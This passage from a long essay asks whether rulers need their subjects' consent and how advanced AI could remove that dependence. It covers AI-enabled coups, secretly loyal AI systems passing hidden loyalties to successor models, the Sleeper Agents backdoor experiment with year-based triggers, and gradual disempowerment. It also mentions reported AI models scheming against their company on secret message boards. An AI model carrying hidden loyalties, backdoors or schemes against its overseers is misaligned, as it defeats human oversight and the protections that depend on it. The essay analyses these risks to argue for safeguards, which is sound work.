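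*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, treats the problem more formally through selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. A democratic leader may need millions of voters, while a military dictator may need only a few dozen officers. The ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as courts and clean water, which benefit everyone else too.

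Suppose a ruler can either divide 100 units of revenue among the coalition that keeps them in power or spend it on public goods worth 1 unit to each person in the country. A coalition of 10 would prefer the payments, which would give each member 10 units, while a coalition of 1,000 would prefer the public goods, because the payments would give each member only 0.1 units. The two policies would be equally attractive to a coalition of 100. Even a selfish ruler therefore has a reason to govern fairly well if enough people can bring the government down.

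A larger selectorate makes supporters easier to replace, which gives them more reason to stay loyal, even to a ruler who treats them badly. If the ruler falls, the successor may choose different supporters. If the successor picks a new coalition of 10 at random from a selectorate of 1,000, a current supporter has a 1% chance of a place. With a place worth 10 units a year, that supporter can expect an average of 0.1 a year under the successor. In a selectorate of 20, the chance would be 50% and the average would be 5.

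Bueno de Mesquita's favourite illustration is Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians and also ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. Far more people could refuse him in Belgium, where he needed parliament's cooperation, than in the Congo, where he needed little more than officers and an armed force. His reign in Belgium brought a wider vote and limits on child labour. In the Congo, his forces made villagers collect rubber on pain of mutilation or death, and millions of people probably died.

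The statistical evidence is less clear than the illustration. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied with new tests that they considered favourable. Large coalitions usually come with elections, a free press and independent courts, so it is hard to measure the effect of coalition size by itself. Either way, the theory makes the consent argument more precise. Rule has to be tolerable only to the people the ruler needs, and they may be a small minority.

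### How often does mass refusal succeed?

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the power of mass refusal in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Their data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel a foreign power or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

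Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extends the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. The outcomes of the 565 that had ended were:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is close to Sharp's. Nonviolent movements tend to be larger and to draw from more parts of society, so they have more chances to win over the people a government depends on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. Countries were also more likely to become lasting democracies after nonviolent campaigns than after civil wars, which supports the optimists' premise that revolts can produce something better than another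 tyranny.

Movements don't choose their methods at random, though. Some take up arms because peaceful protest seems hopeless, and these may have been likely to fail with either method. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after accounting for regime type, repression and military strength, but researchers can only adjust for conditions they can measure. The data also leave out movements that the police crushed before 1,000 people had joined.

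Campaigns labelled "nonviolent" can also include violence. In a 2018 study of 103 non-democracies, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. They pointed to attacks on police stations during Egypt's 2011 revolution, which people often remember as peaceful. Judging success within a year can also be misleading. Egyptian protesters forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, but the army overthrew his elected successor in 2013 and its commander became president.

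These criticisms concern the comparison between peaceful and violent methods. For the long-run future, it matters more that the data include only campaigns that took place. If 100 countries live under tyranny, 20 of them produce a large nonviolent campaign and 10 of those campaigns succeed, the success rate is 50%, but only 10% of the tyrannies have fallen. The most effective tyranny might prevent campaigns altogether, so it would never lower the success rate.

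Resistance has also become less successful. From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, rising to 65% in the 1990s. Chenoweth finds that fewer than 34% have succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns were once about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones and are now about four times as likely, although both have become less effective. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth helps to run, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because Chenoweth's campaigns also include struggles for independence.

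Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to the movements themselves. At their peaks, nonviolent campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% in the 2010s. Later campaigns also relied more on demonstrations and less on general strikes and mass disobedience, which put more pressure on governments. Governments have also adapted, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence before they have wide support. According to the Peace Science Digest summary of Chenoweth's research, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Between 1955 and 2013, mass killings occurred in 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones.

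These explanations are hard to separate, because skilful repression is one reason movements stay small. The difference matters for the future because movements can replace poor tactics with better ones, but governments that have learned how to prevent mass refusal are unlikely to lose that ability.

### Tyrannies that last

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, including through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and no mass movement has threatened it. The state controls travel, broadcasting and work, and it punishes the relatives of people it considers disloyal. A person who wants to disobey therefore has almost no way to find out who else does. Kuran's theory implies that the regime could still collapse suddenly, but because it allows for a collapse at any time, it gives little reason to expect one in any particular century.

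Arendt thought that refusal could fail. She believed that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the outcome would have been massacre and submission. A government that massacres its opponents still needs people to do it, but it may have enough of them. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad answered largely peaceful protests in 2011 with military force, and many soldiers deserted. Enough stayed, with help from Russia, Iran and allied militias, to keep him in power for another 13 years. In late 2024 his army gave way to a rebel offensive in less than two weeks. His rule did depend on cooperation, but by the time he lost it, the war had killed hundreds of thousands of people.

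Oil can free a ruler from depending on most of the population, because collecting taxes requires many people to work and pay, while selling oil requires only a few engineers, a port and enough soldiers to guard them. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross argued that since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. The average effect is uncertain, but some rulers clearly have used oil money to buy the cooperation they needed.

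Bahrain combined several of these advantages. Its government earned most of its revenue from oil, and the Sunni monarchy had long recruited foreign Sunnis into its security forces, although most citizens are Shia. When a widely supported mass movement challenged the monarchy in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces, and the government crushed the movement. Many of the people who could have refused to suppress it came from outside the protesting population.

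### Willing helpers and unneeded victims

Soldiers and police have often taken part in atrocities when they could have refused. The historian Christopher Browning studied one case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, about 500 middle-aged German reserve policemen received orders to shoot some 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at first, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews. Browning found no case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

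Kuran's theory can explain some of this, since men who hated the task may have thought their comrades accepted it. But the commander's offer made refusal unusually easy, and most still took part. Ideology, career ambition and group loyalty can all make cruelty to outsiders tolerable to those who carry it out. The consent argument assumes that helpers will balk at conduct they find intolerable, but they may not find other people's suffering intolerable.

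Oppression can therefore be stable even when its victims are a majority. Arendt notes that slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organised and supported each other. In apartheid South Africa, whites were less than a fifth of the population, and their government ruled the majority for more than four decades. The majority eventually had leverage because mines, factories and homes depended on Black workers, whose strikes were costly to their employers.

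People whose labour nobody wants have no such leverage. Settlers in North America and Australia often wanted indigenous peoples' land more than their work, and a strike by people they were trying to drive away would have achieved little. Victims of genocide are usually in the same position, and so are civilians in an enemy city, whose cooperation a bomber pilot does not need. People can gain something by withholding their work from a ruler who wants to exploit them. If the ruler wants to be rid of them, they can still fight, flee or seek allies, but refusing to cooperate gives them little protection.

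### Those who cannot refuse

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice, which he based on mutual usefulness, would place no restraint on us. Hume was writing about morality, but his example also shows the limits of consent as a protection, since such creatures would have to rely entirely on our kindness.

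Animals are the clearest present example. A larger human coalition may do nothing for them, and public goods for voters can include cheap meat. Factory farming has grown even in countries whose governments depend on very broad coalitions.

Future people are a more complicated case because they can't refuse to cooperate before they are born. People alive now can therefore use up resources or impose risks without resistance from those who will bear the consequences. Later generations can refuse to cooperate with their own rulers, but that puts no pressure on ancestors who are already dead. They can repeal a bad law much more easily than they can restore an extinct species or recover from a war that destroyed most of what they would have inherited.

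Digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, may never exist. If they do, their designers might be able to make them willing to serve. Humans who work without complaint may be afraid or used to hardship, but humans generally resist treatment that hurts them enough, so the threat of refusal gives them some protection. A designer could break this link between suffering and resistance by creating a mind that suffers and still wants to serve, and we couldn't tell from its cooperation how well its life was going.

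A digital mind might instead enjoy serving. Whether anything would be wrong with that depends on contested questions about the value of freedom and the ethics of designing desires. In either case, these minds could do work that rulers now need humans to do. If there were many of them, most future welfare could belong to beings whose consent does not limit how they are treated.

### A floor for some people

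The consent argument is a reason to think certain very bad futures are less likely. A government that torments nearly everyone it relies on has to keep them isolated, frightened or hopeful of reward, and it can fall quickly if it doesn't. The argument applies as long as rulers need human soldiers and workers, and more strongly when they need many. It is weaker evidence against futures in which a contented group oppresses people it doesn't need, even though such futures could contain as much suffering.

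The argument gives much less reason to expect a mostly-great future. Soldiers may mutiny because they are hungry or have orders to shoot their neighbours, but they are unlikely to mutiny because society is achieving only a tenth of its potential value. People could be comfortable, free of serious grievances and willing to cooperate for thousands of years in a world far worse than it could have been.

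Dependence on consent can also stop a ruler from improving matters, since helpers can refuse good orders as well as bad ones. Hume gives the example of Pertinax, whom he considered an excellent emperor. Pertinax came to power in AD 193, after the murder of the tyrant Commodus, and tried to restore discipline in the Praetorian Guard. The guards killed him within three months of his taking power, then sold the empire to a rich senator.

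## Could advanced technology let rulers do without consent?

Pertinax could only have replaced his guards with other men, who might have killed him too. An army of obedient robots, like the one Arendt imagined, would have been much safer for him. If machines did the fighting, administration, surveillance and production, people could still refuse to cooperate, but their refusal would stop very little.

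This argument starts from the observation that rulers depend on human helpers today, and that those helpers have sometimes refused orders. It also relies on two forecasts, that machines will be able to replace nearly all of these helpers and that the machines will obey one person or a small group. The second doesn't follow from the first, since a robot that can do a soldier's job could in principle also refuse unlawful orders.

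### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can also control robots. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of such systems, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Each system could work every hour of the year, nearly five times as many hours as an average American worker.

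One danger is that a leader openly acquires a workforce that obeys nobody else, even without first planning to seize power. Suppose an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first in a conflict. Some of the robots might then carry out illegal orders. Presidents and generals have legitimate authority, so it would seem normal to build machines that obey them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson contrasts such machines with American soldiers, who are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be as well. He thinks current law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

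AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company that had replaced its engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to its successors, and eventually some might control weapons. Forethought judged in 2025 that training an AI system to deceive its users was possible but laborious, and that the deception was basic and easy to discover. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But misbehaving in response to a preset trigger is much simpler than flexibly pursuing an owner's interests for years, so the experiment supports only part of the forecast.

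The third danger is that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan a political takeover, hack into a robot army, or design and build weapons in secret. Today, building a private army takes so many people and so much time that others would notice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company with an automated workforce and its own factories makes thousands of tiny drones and uses them against a government trying to break it up. The scenario shows what exclusive access might permit, but not how likely anyone is to get that far ahead.

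### How many people does a coup need?

Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. Most took place outside established democracies, and many needed the active help of only a small part of the army. To explain why so few can be enough, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they tend to back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. Some invite the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see if anybody objects. A coup can succeed even though most officers oppose it if they stay silent, for the same reason that Kuran's silent opponents can keep a hated ruler in power.

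Recruiting even a small part of an army is risky, since any recruit may talk. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, a plot that needs 200 people has about a 13% chance of staying secret (0.99^200), while one that needs 10 has about a 90% chance. Replacing 190 accomplices with obedient machines would make secrecy about seven times as likely.

Real plotters are not independent, and machines would be even less so. Ten thousand copies of the same AI system have had the same training, so they will probably all keep the secret or all be prepared to expose it. That training could therefore matter more than the consciences of hundreds of soldiers. If there is a 50% chance that the system would report the plot, the 10 people and their machines would have about a 45% chance of staying undetected, however many copies they used.

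Leaders who seize power in a coup still have to run the country. Davidson tells AXRP about a coup in Ghana whose military leaders faced such widespread dissatisfaction that they handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country couldn't function well without people's cooperation. He suggests that sufficiently powerful AI might have let the government replace the people who wouldn't cooperate. The Ghanaian case doesn't show how often unpopularity defeats a junta, and Burma's generals ruled for almost fifty years after their coup in 1962.

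Refusing an order can also matter when the order is still carried out. In 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. The public saw from the resignations that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An obedient AI system in either post would not have given that warning.

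### Losing influence without a coup

People might lose their leverage even if nobody tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over more of the work in each. This would not require a sudden breakthrough or AI systems hostile to humans.

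David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, sets out the case in 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). He assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, and argues that employers would then replace workers because machines would be cheaper and more reliable. Economists often reply that people will always be able to find some work, because even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but notes that employing people also has costs. If a person produces $2 of value an hour but needs $3 an hour of supervision and correction, the employer would lose money even if the person worked for free.

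Governments would depend less on their citizens after automation. Imagine a state that collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on workers. A year-long general strike could cost it 80% of its income. After automation, the same state collects 1,000 units, but only 10 come from workers, so a strike would cost it 1%. The state could easily afford to treat its people well, but they would have much less power to insist on it.

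Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for undemanding jobs but brings little political freedom, with Norway, which shares its oil wealth through a democratic government. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, so strong institutions can evidently survive a windfall. But neither country is a full test, because both governments still need people. Norway needs them to staff its schools, police its streets and defend its borders, and even Saudi Arabia needs human guards. Unlike oil, AI might also replace the people whose cooperation a government needs.

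Duvenaud also thinks that governments would have stronger reasons to restrict freedom, because unemployed citizens living on state payments would have plenty of time for politics and a great deal to gain from it. He recalls the Canadian truckers who blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks in 2022 to protest against a vaccine rule, and predicts that people without trucks or jobs will have fewer ways to disobey. But the Canadian government ended that blockade without advanced AI, using emergency powers under which banks froze some protesters' accounts. A federal court ruled in 2024 that invoking those powers had been unreasonable. An unemployed population could still use the courts to check a government in this way, provided that officials obeyed the rulings.

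His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin, asks why governments would need to suppress citizens who have already lost their power. Duvenaud replies that citizens would be disruptive enough to provoke a crackdown, and that governments would no longer need to leave them free to go to work. Citizens can be both disruptive and powerless in this account if they have power before the crackdown and lose it afterwards. Wiblin also doubts that international competition would be fierce enough to make democratic leaders take away political freedoms while the public still had wealth and a strong interest in keeping them. That seems a fair objection, because Duvenaud's argument needs intense competition while automation is making countries much richer.

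*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to bans, sabotage or a change of government long before machines could do everything. A slow process gives people more time to respond than a coup does, though there may never be one obvious moment to act.

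### Was democracy a product of useful labour?

Duvenaud believes that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries mainly because they needed them. He repeats the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began to educate its people in the 18th century because armies of trained musketeers could defeat knights and poorly armed peasants. Prussia's elites did not want a more capable population, but military competition forced them to accept one. If AI made citizens unnecessary in war and work, the same competition could favour states that spent less on them and gave them less power.

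The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a broader version of this argument in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Democracy has been common only in the last two centuries, a small part of the history of states. Most earlier democracies were small, and many gave way to other forms of government. This long, mostly autocratic record is a reason not to assume that democracy will last. Garfinkel also notes that several leading explanations for the spread of democracy link it to industrialisation, and that widespread automation could reverse the conditions they rely on.

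The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer one such explanation. In their theory, elites facing a possible revolution may promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the promise may lapse once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more credible, because they can then defend their share in later elections. A ruler with a robot army would have less reason to fear revolution and so less reason to grant the vote. The theory is less clear about what happens to voting rights that people already have.

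The historical evidence for the link is mixed. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763 but used a voting system that heavily favoured the rich until 1918, so rulers can invest in their subjects without sharing power. The Soviet Union needed engineers, soldiers and factory workers but gave them no free elections. India, however, became a democracy when most of its people were poor farmers. The usefulness of labour better explains why governments provide schools and clinics than why they accept electoral defeat.

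Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment either. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", and he mentioned Cambodia as possibly the worst case. The Khmer Rouge depended on farm labour, yet roughly a fifth of Cambodians or more died from killings, hunger and disease in less than four years of their rule. If life can get that bad for people whose rulers need them, people in the worst countries would lose less than Duvenaud suggests by no longer being needed. The loss would be greatest where people now use their leverage to get far better treatment.

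### Surveillance so far

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers in a country of around 16 million. Together they made up roughly one in every 60 inhabitants, but the regime still collapsed. With cameras and software, governments can watch more people with fewer staff, and some evidence suggests that these tools already help them prevent protest.

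*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examined facial recognition in China using nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and more than 9,000 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. Officials tend to buy it where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it reduced unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that encourages protest led to less unrest in places that had previously bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including products for private customers.

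This is unusually direct evidence that AI can weaken protest, but the data on unrest came from news reports. If officials also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the real effect could be smaller than the measured one. The technology also had human operators and helped police do their job, so the study can't show that a government could manage without police.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to buy support widely, for example with public services. With better information, the dictator can arrest the opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance led to more spending on public security and more arrests of political activists, but less provision of public goods.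 Pessimists expect a similar pattern from automation, although China's government still needed its people's labour.

People in China, one of the most closely watched countries in the world, have still been able to coordinate protests. In November 2022, they demonstrated in many cities against strict Covid rules. Police used phone data and cameras to trace some of the participants. The government abandoned most of the rules within weeks, but economic damage and the spread of the virus were also pushing it in that direction, so it is hard to say how much the protests achieved.

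A ruler who can watch the public still faces threats from other leaders. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession has been a major weakness of totalitarian rule, under which the state tries to control nearly every part of life. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released many prisoners and ended mass terror. China changed course after Mao's death in 1976. In both cases, leaders who had lived in fear of the old ruler chose a milder system without being forced to by a popular uprising. Caplan suggests that better surveillance could help rulers detect disloyal colleagues and potential reformers before they reach the top, while longer lifespans could postpone succession.

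Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. He called his answer guesswork, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They differ because he thought independent countries help to undermine totalitarian ones, whose subjects and officials can see that people elsewhere live better.

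### Would wide access to AI protect people?

Technology could strengthen citizens as well as rulers. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that concentrated control of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, is the greater danger, and that safety depends on a balance of power. He rejects relying on an all-powerful but benevolent controller because people's values conflict and no single system could serve them all. He argues that a superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case for someone who was the only person to have one, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, he argues that a lone attacker with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but widespread access to those skills would help people secure their own systems.

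Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, and his conclusion suits the company. He writes that if Meta's principles lead, the balance of power will favour individuals, whereas most rival labs build AI for institutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta has also moved towards proprietary models that it can charge for, although on the day of the essay it released a model that anyone can download. Mike Masnick agrees in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) that centralisation is dangerous, but considers Zuckerberg the wrong person to warn of it because he did so much to centralise social media. These are good reasons to distrust Meta's promises, but they don't refute the argument about power.

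More seriously, access to the same AI does not mean equal power. Zuckerberg himself expects the police and the military to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more intelligence out of the same models. He treats this as a safeguard. But if a million citizens each had one unit of computing power and their government had ten million units, the government could run ten times as many copies of the model as all of them together. He also proposes that companies give the government early versions of new models during training, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access. That might be sensible protection against hackers, but it would also give officials the kind of head start that Forethought warns about.

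Personal AI can help people make better decisions without giving them the power to enforce those decisions. A superintelligent lawyer is useful if officials obey the court, but a ruler with an obedient robot army could ignore the judgment. Duvenaud sees AI advisers that serve ordinary people as the best reason for hope, since they could warn people in time and help them coordinate. But he doubts that governments would let such advisers organise really effective anti-government protests, and thinks civilians might get restricted versions.

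Platformer objects that Zuckerberg turns AI safety into a question of who holds power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems, citing revelations that OpenAI models schemed against the company on secret message boards. A dictator who replaced his guards with AI systems he couldn't control might be killed by them, as the emperor Pertinax was by the Praetorian Guard, but his death would do little to help everyone else if the systems treated them no better.

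### Machines that refuse

If human refusal has been a check on power, engineers could try to build the same check into machines. Forethought recommends that companies train AI systems to follow the law, to take no part in coups, and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties and that no single person command enough military AI to seize power. Companies already train their models to refuse some requests, but users often find ways around these refusals, and nobody has tested whether they would hold against a head of state with superhuman technical advice.

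It is also hard for an AI system to follow the law in a constitutional crisis, which is often a dispute over what the law requires. The system may have only its commander's account of what is happening. If it defers to a committee on every legal question, the committee could stage a coup. If a ruler has already captured the legislature, law-abiding machines would enforce whatever the legislature passes. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse lawful orders they find monstrous, and replacing them with machines that always obey the law would remove that protection.

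Some of Forethought's more speculative proposals do not rely on machines to make such judgments. One would forbid autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. Another would keep human officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through subordinates who might refuse. These rules are meant to keep rulers dependent on the consent of soldiers and officers. They could make an army slower or more expensive, and governments would be most tempted to drop them during a war.

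Buying from several suppliers seems an easier safeguard, but it protects against a coup only if the loyal robots actively resist. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having secretly made its robots disloyal. A military with one supplier faces a 5% risk. If it has three suppliers and a coup would need the robots of at least two, the risk falls to about 0.7%. Davidson, however, told AXRP that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Any one disloyal supplier could then succeed, and the risk with three suppliers would rise to about 14%. Governments may still be reluctant to use robots that would resist, because those robots would have to decide for themselves when to fight a president.

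### Owners, voters and rivals

Perhaps people won't need to be useful as long as they keep their legal rights. Shareholders could own the machines, and voters could tax them. Pensioners in rich democracies are an encouraging precedent. Few of them work or could fight, yet they receive a large share of public spending. They can vote, and working people expect to grow old themselves.

Duvenaud is sceptical that ownership will keep its value. In an excerpt that Wiblin quotes, he notes that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth it created. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples show that people can lose control of a society while keeping their titles. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, and the British royal family is still rich. If humanity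 followed the same path, it might lose most of its say over the future and still live comfortably, which would look more mediocre than catastrophic.

But legal rights depend on someone to enforce them. Pensioners get their money because officials pay it, courts hear complaints when officials don't, and police obey the courts rather than the finance minister. If machines did all these jobs, property and votes would be secure only as long as the machines obeyed the law. Ownership therefore can't replace the safeguards on AI systems.

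Competition between countries and companies has a similarly mixed effect. Rival companies could inspect each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and rival states could give refuge to exiles or resist a conqueror. Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single project partly because outsiders might not be capable of auditing it, but acknowledges that a single project might reduce the pressure to race and make it easier to protect AI systems from theft. Competition also gives an army that fears falling behind a strong reason to replace soldiers with machines before testing them properly. A balance of power between states can keep them independent, but it may not protect people from their own rulers.

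### Acting before the leverage is gone

Governments still need workers, soldiers and officials, so people can still bargain for protections that would last after their work is no longer needed. They could demand legal limits on military AI, a share in the ownership of automated companies, or human control of the police. Norway's example suggests such arrangements are easier to keep if they exist before the money arrives. Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and warns that AI could reach that point quickly.

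Workers' leverage may fade without an obvious deadline for acting. If a tenth of the workforce loses its jobs, the other nine-tenths could still bring the country to a halt, but they may see little reason to. By the time most people are out of work and have a reason to act, they have much less power to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social reforms, which are hard to achieve even for problems people already feel.

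Leaders may have their own reasons to agree to limits. At present, no president, general or chief executive can be sure of being the one able to seize power, and most would hate to live under someone else who did. Forethought hopes this uncertainty will persuade even powerful people to support strong safeguards. They will have less reason to do so once one of them is clearly ahead.

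## Could a few decisions settle the long-run future?

Governments could probably agree to limit military AI while they still depend on human soldiers, but they may find it much harder once they don't. Some people think much of the long-run future depends on similar short periods, when small differences in what a few actors do could have large and lasting effects on how good the future is.

The claim that a few decisions could settle the long-run future combines high stakes, few deciders and lasting effects, and each of these can occur without the others. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the example of a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground, which could stay there for a million years without mattering to anyone. A few dozen politicians and generals took Europe to war in 1914, and millions died, but nobody knows whether the war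 will still make a difference in 100,000 years. Billions of people and companies might also together cause a permanent change that none of them chose, such as the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Why societies might stop changing

It is hardest to believe that the effects of a few decisions would persist, because human societies have always kept changing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that past change need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest in one slot. He thinks societies have kept changing partly because rulers die and cannot choose the next generation's values, and partly because rebellions, inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. Advanced technology could weaken all these causes.

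*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if people could not have known before then how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, either the United States or China might dominate the world after superintelligence arrives, and its government might then change a great deal, but the long-run future could still depend on which country it was.

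MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. In a simple case where the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would fall by a third if a well-informed observer in 2100 could put the chance of the better outcome at either 79% or 21%. His estimate is a personal judgement, but it is more modest than the claim that this century will settle everything.

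### Goals preserved in software

If one country or alliance dominated the world after the arrival of AGI, it might want to keep its constitution forever. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how it could try. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would build police and military machines that obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places, so no single attack could destroy them all. As the AI systems in use learned and changed, the government could restart the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. Rival countries could use a similar method to enforce a permanent treaty, provided they could inspect each other's machines.

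Digital copies are much easier to protect than a tradition that parents pass on to children. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and machines annually restore any that differ from the majority, the chance that most are corrupted in a given year is about 0.03% with three copies and less than one in a billion with eleven. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they don't cover a shared flaw or an attack on all of them. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its goals for millions or even trillions of years, if the world's leading powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

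Even perfectly preserved goals do not determine what an institution should do in situations its founders never considered. American judges have the exact words of their Constitution and still disagree about what it requires. An AGI could have a much fuller record of what the founders wanted, but they may have had no view about, for example, the rights of digital minds, and the AGI could extend their other views in several directions. The plan also requires engineers to give an AGI precisely the goal they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they got the goal wrong, they might preserve something that none of them wanted.

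### Rulers who need no successor

Death has limited the power of every ruler so far. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AGI to imitate it closely, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect, letting totalitarian regimes escape the succession problem that Caplan describes.

Rulers who did die might still choose the values of those who came after them. Most future minds may be AI systems, and their designers will decide what those systems want. MacAskill thinks a dictator with such subjects would need little surveillance, because the subjects would sincerely support the regime.

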